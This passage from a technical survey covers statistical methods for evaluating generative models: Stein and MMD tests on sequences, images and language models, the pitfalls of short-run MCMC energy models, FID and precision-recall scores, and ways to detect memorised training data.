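| Random walks with opposite memory, 8 long sequences | 0.22 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Different starting symbols, 30 short sequences | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Average length of 20 instead of 8 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.69 |

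Allowing edits at any position lets the test use evidence from the whole sequence. The positions of the edits seem to matter more than their number, since limiting each position to a few replacement symbols did not notably affect power.

The first row favours the Stein test because the model gives a very low probability to repeating a symbol, so deleting a repeated symbol makes a sequence thousands of times more probable. The unrelated chains give a fairer comparison, and the Stein test with edits allowed anywhere in the sequence beat the MMD test there too.

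The last row shows a serious weakness of the test. The data sequences are 2.5 times as long as the model predicts, which alone gives a KL divergence of 0.65 nats per sequence. But the model stops after each symbol with probability 1/8 and the data with probability 1/20, so the ratio between the probabilities of a sequence and the same sequence with one more symbol is wrong by a factor of only 0.95/0.875 ≈ 1.09. These small errors add up in the likelihood, but the test only compares sequences that are one edit apart. The kernel may make this worse because it is scaled to depend little on length. Baum and colleagues advise using a separate classical test for lengths if they matter.

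If replacements are the only edits allowed, sequences of different lengths form completely separate clusters, and no amount of data will reveal that a model has the wrong proportion of each length. Even so, the replacement-only version did slightly better on average over the 12 pairs with the run-counting kernel, because insertions and deletions added more noise than information.

The choice of kernel can also make the test miss errors. In another pair, the model generated independent bits, while each bit in the data depended on the one before. With replacements allowed at any position, the test rejected the model in 0.5% of trials using the run-counting kernel and in 81.5% using a kernel that compares sequences position by position.

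### Biological sequences

For DNA and proteins, the neighbours can be sequences one mutation apart. *A Kernelized Stein Discrepancy for Biological Sequences* (2023) introduces the KSD-B, which handles variable lengths and can use biological measures of distance between sequences. Unlike earlier discrete KSDs, it is guaranteed to detect both convergence and non-convergence of distributions over sequences. The paper applies it to synthetic and real data and to leading machine-learning models. An earlier workshop version, *Kernelized Stein Discrepancies for Biological Sequences*, also proposes using it to choose a small, representative set of a model's sequences for laboratory testing.

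The guarantee matters because popular kernels for biological sequences can fail severely at telling distributions apart, as *Biological Sequence Kernels with Guaranteed Flexibility* (Amin, Marks and Weinstein, 2025) shows.

When a model is easy to sample, ratios may be unnecessary. *Kernel-Based Evaluation of Conditional Biological Sequence Models* (Glaser, Paul and colleagues, 2025) describes an extension of the MMD to models that generate a sequence for a given input. Glaser, Paul and colleagues tested ProteinMPNN, which proposes amino-acid sequences for a protein structure, and rejected its fit for various protein families.

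### What the ratios cost

For continuous data, one backward pass through a neural energy gives every component of the score. For a 28 by 28 on-off image, the evaluator needs the energy of the image and of the 784 neighbours made by flipping one pixel, so 1,000 images require 785,000 forward passes. Boltzmann machines are an exception, because the effect of flipping a pixel involves only that pixel's weights. For other models, a backward pass that treats the pixels as continuous can approximate all the probability ratios between an image and its neighbours at once, but the critics then no longer average exactly zero under the model.

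The table of pairs also takes more computation. Yang and colleagues' Stein kernel needs about four kernel values per pixel for each pair of images. Baum and colleagues' version compares every neighbour of one point with every neighbour of the other, which would mean about 615,000 combinations per pair of these images. With Yang and colleagues' operator, an evaluator can save time by using a random subset of the pixels, because each variable's term averages zero on its own. The test remains valid but checks only how those pixels depend on the rest.

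The ratios are even harder to compute for large language models. A text of 100 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 5 million single-token replacements. An ordinary language model, which predicts each token from those before it, gives the ratios for the final token in a single pass. But replacing an earlier token changes the predictions for everything after it, so each alternative needs another pass. Even with only 16 alternatives per position, 1,000 texts would take about 1.6 million passes.

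An autoregressive language model has an exact likelihood, so a Stein test is mainly useful for examining only part of its output. For example, the distribution of the questions it writes has an unknown normalising constant, the total probability of all questions. Baum and colleagues tested this with GPT-2 (2019). The model distribution consisted of questions that GPT-2 produced within five tokens of the prompt "How are", and the data mixed these with questions from the prompt "Where is". With 50 questions, and edits only to the token before the question mark, the Stein tests had higher power than an MMD test.

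Questions were easy to generate in this small demonstration, so the MMD test was practical. Keeping only the 16 most likely tokens also broke some of the links between sentences. Such edits can only turn "Where is my pigeon?" into "Where is the cat?" by way of "Where is my?", which the model would probably never produce. A test that relies on these edits might therefore miss wrong proportions between groups of questions.

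Some discrete diffusion models for text provide ratios directly. The network that Lou, Meng and Ermon introduced in 2023 estimates the ratios for many single-token replacements of a noisy text in one pass. This would remove most of the computation, but the estimates may not fit any distribution. The true ratios around the earlier cycle of states multiply to 0.6 × 0.667 × 2.5 = 1, but a network's estimates may not. If they don't, a rejection may be due to this inconsistency rather than a poor fit.

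### Generators with neither energy nor score

A GAN gives an evaluator only samples. Xu and Reinert (2022), in *A Kernelised Stein Statistic for Assessing Implicit Generative Models*, estimate the missing score from those samples. (They had earlier built a similar test, AgraSSt, for generators of graphs.) Their method for continuous data relies on the fact that

∂ log q(x)/∂xᵢ = ∂ log q(xᵢ | the other coordinates)/∂xᵢ

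which holds because the density of the other coordinates doesn't involve xᵢ. The problem in many dimensions thus becomes a series of one-dimensional ones:

1. Generate N samples from the model and pick some coordinates at random.
2. For each of these coordinates, fit the conditional score to the generated samples by score matching.
3. Put the fitted scores into the KSD formula and compute it for the n real data points.
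4. Generate many new datasets of n points and compute the same statistic for each. Reject the model at the 0.05 level if the real data's value exceeds 95% of these.

Step 4 protects the test from errors in step 2. If the model is correct, a badly fitted score affects the real and generated datasets alike, so it can reduce the test's power without raising its level. Conditioning on every other coordinate is difficult with few samples, so Xu and Reinert also tried conditioning only on their mean. That version can't distinguish two distributions in which each coordinate depends on the mean of the others in the same way.

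The experiments on image generators used 100 real handwritten digits with 600 generated ones, and 200 real CIFAR-10 photographs with 800 generated ones. The baseline was MMDAgg, a two-sample test that combines several kernels. The table shows how often each test rejected the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level.

| Source of the images | Estimated score | Estimated score, given the mean | MMDAgg |
|---|---|---|---|
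| Digits: convolutional GAN | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Digits: variational autoencoder | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Digits: real images | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Photographs: convolutional GAN | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Photographs: score-based model | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Photographs: CIFAR-10.1 (real) | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Photographs: CIFAR-10 (real) | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The new tests had more power than MMDAgg while keeping false rejections near or below 5%. But they were run on images shrunk to 7 by 7 or 8 by 8 pixels, so the results don't cover fine detail. All three tests rejected CIFAR-10.1, a separate collection of real photographs, more often than the GAN's output, so a high rejection rate doesn't mean that the images look unrealistic.

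The KSD's main advantage over a two-sample test is that it needs no samples from the model. Estimating the score from generated samples loses this advantage. The estimated score contains no information that wasn't already in the samples, so the method is in effect a two-sample test that uses the generated data to learn a statistic.

Xu and Reinert argue that the test makes better use of a generator's unlimited output, because standard MMD tests reject too many correct models when one sample is much larger than the other. However, that problem comes from how those tests set their thresholds, and Step 4 would work equally well for an MMD computed with a million generated images. The remaining argument for the test is its higher power in these experiments, which used only 600 to 800 generated images per test. In a simulation with Gaussian data, MMDAgg also gained power as the number of generated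 samples grew, though more slowly, so the comparison could look different with a very large number.

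## Judging a model by its samples

Developers of image models mostly judge them by their samples. An energy-based model's samples depend on the MCMC sampler as well as the energy, so judging the samples evaluates both together.

A recent image model shows the difficulty. In *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis*, Lee, Gladstone and Du (2026) trained an energy with 40-step Langevin runs and judged it by the Fréchet inception distance (FID, explained below), for which lower is better. The trained model got its best FID, 3.82, with 60 steps. Longer runs made the score worse, although the energy was the same. With exact MCMC steps, longer runs could only bring the samples closer to the model's distribution, so the worse scores would be evidence against the energy. But Lee and colleagues tune the step size and the noise separately, which they acknowledge biases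 the sampler, so the fault could lie with either the energy or the sampler.

### Good samples from a bad density

Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues (2019), in *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models*, showed that a model can produce realistic samples even when its density fits the data poorly. They trained neural energies using runs of 100 Langevin steps from random noise. After training, 100 steps from fresh noise produced realistic and varied digits, flowers and faces. Much longer runs produced oversaturated, unrealistic images with far lower energy, so the model's density favours these images over real photographs. They found the same problem in every earlier neural energy they examined.

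This happens because training lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of the points where the chains stop. The network can do both by learning slopes just steep enough to carry a chain from noise to a realistic image in 100 steps, regardless of where the chain would go if it ran longer. To get a realistic density, Nijkamp and colleagues had to match the sampling noise to the scale of the data and run many more steps per update. They needed about 20,000 when chains started from noise, or 500 when each chain continued from where it had stopped at an earlier update.

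Later work has confirmed and explained the finding. In *Explaining the effects of non-convergent MCMC in the training of Energy-Based Models*, Agoritsas, Catania and colleagues (2023) proved that once such training has converged, the samples match the data in every statistic that the training adjusts. This holds only if the sampler uses the same update rule, starting distribution and run length as in training.

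Their Gaussian case can be worked out exactly. The data come from N(0, 1), the energy is Jx²/2, and every chain starts at zero. After Langevin sampling for a time k, with infinitely small steps, the samples have variance (1 − exp(−2Jk))/J. Training adjusts J until this variance equals 1.

| Run length in training, k | Variance of samples at time k | Variance at time 2k | Variance of the model's density | KL divergence of the density (nats) |
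|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 1.69 | 3.19 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.20 | 1.26 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

In all three rows the samples at time k follow N(0, 1) exactly, so no test of them could reveal a fault. Yet the density in the first row has more than three times the correct variance. If k is below 0.5, J is negative, so the energy falls without limit away from zero and no density exists.

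Researchers now treat the problem as established. *Energy Discrepancies* (2023) cites it as a reason to train without MCMC, and *Minimal-Dissipation Learning for Energy-Based Models* (2025) repeats that models trained with very short runs are not true energy-based models of the data. *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model* (Nijkamp, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) instead treats the short run itself as the model. Sample tests are then the right way to evaluate the model, but they don't justify using the energy for anything else. For example, Lee and colleagues also use their energy to detect unusual inputs, and a good FID is not evidence that the energy ranks inputs correctly.

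Even if the sampler converges slowly, an evaluator can test the density by starting chains at held-out data points, running them for any length of time, and comparing the end points with other held-out data. If the model is correct, the chains start in its distribution and valid MCMC steps keep them there. In the first row of the table, chains started from the data would reach a variance of 2.02 after a time of 1, which exposes the error. The check can't reveal wrong weights for separate clusters, because the chains rarely cross between them.

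### Two-sample tests

A two-sample test compares n data points x with m model samples y. Gretton and colleagues developed the MMD test, which estimates the three averages in the earlier MMD formula from pairs of data points, pairs of samples, and pairs with one of each. As with the KSD, the unbiased estimate leaves out each point's pair with itself and can be negative.

The threshold comes from a permutation test. If both sets come from the same distribution, the labels "data" and "model" are arbitrary. The analyst pools the points, randomly splits them into new sets of sizes n and m, and recomputes the estimate, repeating the split and the calculation, say, 999 times. The test rejects the model at the 0.05 level if the original estimate is among the largest 50 of the 1,000 values.

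Suppose the data are {0, 1} and the samples are {2, 3}. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, the estimate is 0.769. The other two ways to divide the four points into pairs give −0.645 and −0.124. The original value is the largest of the three, so the p-value is 1/3, the smallest possible with four points. With ten points in each set, there are 92,378 ways to divide them.

The permutation test's false-positive rate never exceeds the stated level, even in small samples, whereas the bootstraps for the KSD control it only approximately. The permutation test requires independent points, so an analyst using MCMC should take one point from each of many separate chains. Setting the kernel width to the median distance between the pooled points preserves the test's level, because shuffling the labels doesn't change that distance.

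A classifier can replace the kernel, as Lopez-Paz and Oquab showed in 2017. The analyst trains it to distinguish data points from model samples, using equal numbers of each, then measures its accuracy on fresh points. If the two distributions are the same, each guess is right with probability one half. With 1,000 independent test points, the analyst can reject the model at the 0.05 level if the accuracy exceeds about 52.6%. The best possible accuracy is ½ + ½V, where V is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. For the earlier model A, N(0.78, 1), and data from N(0, 1), the best possible accuracy is 65%.

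Like a poorly trained neural critic, a poorly trained classifier doesn't raise the test's false-positive rate, but it makes a pass hard to interpret. A well-trained classifier may rely on differences that don't matter. For example, if the real images have whole-number pixel values and the generated ones don't, a classifier could separate them perfectly, so the analyst should first round both in the same way.

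### Compared with Stein tests

Two-sample tests are the natural choice when exact samples take little computation, as with normalising flows and autoregressive models, or when the model has no usable score, as with GANs. They also detect wrong cluster weights. In the earlier example, the data come only from a cluster at −6, but the model puts half its probability in another at +6. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, MMD² is 0.29, whereas KSD² is below 4 × 10^−16. Of 20 exact samples from the model, about ten would fall near +6, where there are no data.

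MCMC can remove this advantage. Chains that start at the data never leave the left cluster, so the model appears perfect. If the chains start from noise centred on zero, about half end up in each cluster, whatever weights the model gives them, so the test measures the starting distribution.

Stein tests are better when samples are unreliable or take a lot of computation, and when the model's density contains details that a moderate number of samples can't reveal. In the earlier experiments, MMD tests had less power than all the Stein tests on the larger Boltzmann machines, and less power than KSD tests at telling a normal distribution from two clusters. More model samples reduce the random error on the model's side but not a sampler's bias, so they make the test more likely to reject a correct model when the sampler is biased.

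### Scores for image quality

Distances between raw pixels are a poor guide to whether images look alike, so evaluators usually pass the images through a trained network and compare its outputs, called features. The standard choice is Inception-v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It turns each image into 2,048 numbers. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, give the formula for the Fréchet distance:

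FD = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the features, for real (r) and generated (g) images. With Inception features, this is the FID. The covariance matrix is so large that evaluators typically generate tens of thousands of images to estimate it.

In one dimension the formula reduces to (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)². The table shows its value for the three models from earlier sections, using x itself as the feature and data from N(0, 1). The MMD uses a Gaussian kernel of width 1.

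| Model | Fréchet distance | MMD² | Best classifier accuracy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: N(0.78, 1) | 0.608 | 0.111 | 65.2% | 0.304 |
| B: N(0, 4) | 1 | 0.094 | 66.1% | 0.318 |
| C: N(0, 1/4) | 0.25 | 0.061 | 66.1% | 0.807 |

Model C is the best of the three by Fréchet distance and MMD but the worst by KL divergence. Its samples are all plausible, but it gives very little probability to the data's tails, which greatly lowers its likelihood.

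The FID discards information in two steps. It first reduces each image to 2,048 features, from 196,608 numbers for a 256 by 256 colour image, and any difference that leaves those features unchanged has no effect. It then compares only the features' means and covariances. For example, a variable that is +1 or −1 with equal probability has the same mean and variance as N(0, 1), so the formula gives a distance of zero between them.

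*Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) summarises the main alternatives. The kernel inception distance (KID) is the MMD between the Inception features. It doesn't assume that the features are Gaussian, and it can be estimated without bias. However, its usual kernel, (x·y/d + 1)³, where d is the number of features, compares only averages of products of up to three features. KID is therefore also zero in the example of +1 and −1, where the averages of powers match those of N(0, 1) up to the third power. CMMD, another MMD score, avoids this limitation by using a Gaussian kernel, but it still depends on what its network discards.

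Precision and recall distinguish between two failures: generating unrealistic images and missing some of the variety in the real ones. The evaluator draws a ball around each real image in feature space, reaching to its kth nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside any of these balls. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside balls drawn the same way around generated images. A model that produces convincing images with little variety has high precision and low recall.

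A single outlier can distort these measures, because its ball stretches to its distant neighbours and may cover a large empty region. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) found in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* that the measures also fail to detect when two distributions are identical. They proposed density, which counts how many real balls contain each generated image, and coverage, the share of real balls that contain at least one generated image.

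### When likelihood and sample quality disagree

Theis, van den Oord and Bethge showed in 2016 that a model can have an excellent likelihood and terrible samples. Take a good model q and a source of noise r, and define

q′(x) = 0.01 · q(x) + 0.99 · r(x)

On average, 99 of every 100 samples from q′ are noise. But q′(x) is at least 0.01 · q(x) at every x, so

log q′(x) ≥ log q(x) − ln 100 ≈ log q(x) − 4.6

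The mixture therefore lowers the log-likelihood by at most 4.6 nats per image, however many pixels the image has. For a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, this is 0.0005 bits per dimension. The two best models in the earlier ImageNet64 table differed by 0.05 bits per dimension, about 90 times as much.

Stein tests are no better here, because they are insensitive to how much probability a distant cluster holds. Noise images that look nothing like the data are in effect such a cluster, with 99% of the probability. A person looking at ten of the model's samples would notice the noise immediately.

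The opposite case is the memorising model from the first section. Here it returns a random training image with a tiny amount of added noise, so its samples look perfect. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 per pixel and a held-out digit image is a distance of 5 from the nearest stored image. The image's log-density then contains the term −5²/(2 × 0.01²), which is −125,000 nats. The narrowness of the peaks raises the log-density by far less than this.

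Restricted Boltzmann machines trained on handwritten digits show both kinds of disagreement. Decelle, Furtlehner and Seoane (2021), in *Equilibrium and non-Equilibrium regimes in the learning of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, trained them with ten MCMC steps per update and then sampled from random starting points:

- When the training chains started at the data, the model had a high log-likelihood but produced no digits, even after 100,000 steps.
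- When the training chains started at random, the model produced decent digits after ten steps but had a very poor log-likelihood. Longer runs produced too many ones.
- When each training chain continued from the previous update, the log-likelihood was very high, and proper digits appeared only after very long runs.

The sampler accounts for much of this. The second model is another case of good short-run samples from a bad density. The first model's likelihood is less certain than it looks, because Decelle and colleagues estimated it by annealed importance sampling, which overstates the likelihood if the annealing runs, like the ordinary chains, failed to reach the digits.

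### Testing the scores themselves

In 2023, George Stein and colleagues compared image scores with human judgements. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) reports that they found the FID underrated diffusion models on photographs of faces. They recommended replacing Inception with DINOv2, a newer network trained without labels. Also in 2023, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that the FID is sensitive to how well the generated images match the mix of ImageNet classes, and this can make the score misleading on datasets such as faces.

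Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested six pairs of measures derived from precision and recall, but not the FID, on simple artificial distributions for which the right answer is known. Fourteen of their checks tested whether a measure responds sensibly to a difference. The best measure of realism, probabilistic precision, passed nine of these, and the best measure of diversity, its partner probabilistic recall, passed seven.

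Every measure detected a simple shift in the mean of a Gaussian, but none passed when the distributions differed greatly in one dimension and agreed in many others. Most of the measures use ordinary distances between points, in which the dimensions that agree outweigh the one that differs. None of the diversity measures passed a test in which the model replaced two clusters with one wide cluster.

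Räisä and colleagues conclude that none of these measures can show whether a model is good in absolute terms. Density, for example, should be close to 1 for a perfect model, but it reached about 200 for some bad ones in high dimensions. The size of the real dataset also affected every measure, in many cases even at around 10,000 points. To the objection that real data look nothing like these toy distributions, they reply that a measure that fails in simple settings is unlikely to work in complicated ones. That is reasonable for measures that fail badly, but some of the failures are minor. For example, most measures missed the difference between whole-number and continuous values only when the rounding was very fine.

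The FID also has little room left to measure improvement in the best models. Yang and colleagues report that real ImageNet validation images have an FID of 1.68 against the training images. A generator they trained to minimise the FID directly scored 0.72, although people can still easily tell generated images from real ones. Generators they trained on newer features looked better but had worse FIDs.

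One proposed metric divides a model's Fréchet distance by that of the validation images and averages the ratio over six feature networks, so that real images score 1. The best model in the paper that proposes it scores 1.89. Scoring well on six networks is harder than scoring well on one, though a developer could train on all six.

In November 2026, *The Fault in Our Metrics* compared pairs of ImageNet models using Chamfer distances, which are based on how far each image is from its nearest neighbour in the other set. Lower distances are better.

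| Model | FID | Chamfer fidelity | Chamfer coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting-L | 1.24 | 68.96 | 57.05 |
| iMF-XL/2 | 1.48 | 61.67 | 54.47 |
| StyleGAN-XL | 2.09 | 76.17 | 62.56 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 1.92 | 58.00 | 53.91 |
| IMM, 8 steps | 1.69 | 63.62 | 54.89 |
| JiT-H/16 | 1.65 | 56.58 | 52.65 |

In the first pair, the model with the better FID is worse on both Chamfer distances and on the Fréchet distance with DINOv2 features (213 against 139). The second pair fits the finding by Stein and colleagues, since StyleGAN-XL is a GAN and DiT-XL/2 is a diffusion model. Disagreement between automatic scores shows that a small lead in FID means little, though it doesn't by itself show which score is right.

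Some criticisms of the FID confuse producing attractive images with matching the data distribution. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) reports that making the image generator Stable Diffusion follow its text prompts more strictly improves individual images but worsens the FID. The worse score is a serious fault if the aim is attractive images, but it may be correct if the aim is to match the data distribution, because the images usually become less varied. Lee and colleagues saw the same pattern in their longer runs, where the images became sharper and more typical of their class but covered less of the data.

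Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, found that the reliability of the FID also depends on how the reference dataset is spread out in feature space. Using DINOv2 features or the KID did not remove the effect. They advise using the FID with concentrated datasets, or reporting the dataset's geometry alongside the score.

### Memorised training data

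Sample scores can reward a model for copying. The usual reference for the FID is the training set, so a model that reproduced that set exactly would score zero, while new real photographs score 1.68. Copies of the reference images would also get a perfect Chamfer fidelity score.

Comparing a model's samples with held-out data isn't enough to detect copying of the training data. Suppose a model returns 1,000 different images chosen at random from its 50,000 training images. Those 1,000 images are independent draws from the data distribution, so no test that uses only them and the held-out data can reject the model more often than its significance level. If the model could instead choose the same image more than once, the 1,000 samples would contain about ten matching pairs, which would be the only clue.

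Detecting memorisation requires the training set. Pham measures the distance from each generated image to its nearest training image. For diffusion models trained on small photographs, the distribution of these distances has two separate peaks, and the images in the peak at smaller distances are copies. The share of copies falls as the training set grows, and wider networks can memorise larger sets.

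Pham also finds "spurious" images, which match no training image but recur among the generated ones. They are most common at the transition from memorising to generalising. A check against the training set alone would count them as new, so he also compares each image with a set of generated images four times the size of the training set.

The choice of cut-off between the peaks is partly subjective, and pixel distances can miss copies. Theis and colleagues pointed out that shifting a copied image sideways by a few pixels can make an unrelated training image its nearest neighbour. Features from a neural network are less sensitive to such shifts.

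Decelle and colleagues use a nearest-neighbour measure that can reveal copying without a cut-off. They pool equal numbers of real and generated images and record how often an image's nearest neighbour comes from its own set. If the two sets are indistinguishable, this happens about half the time. If the generated images are copies of the real ones, it happens much less often, because each copied image's nearest neighbour is its copy. A rate well below one half when the real images are from the training set, but not when they are held-out images, indicates memorisation.

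A model that only memorises its training data scores badly on held-out likelihood, but one that mostly memorises can still score well. If r in the mixture above returns near-copies of training images instead of noise, 99% of the samples are near-copies, yet the held-out log-likelihood falls by at most 4.6 nats.
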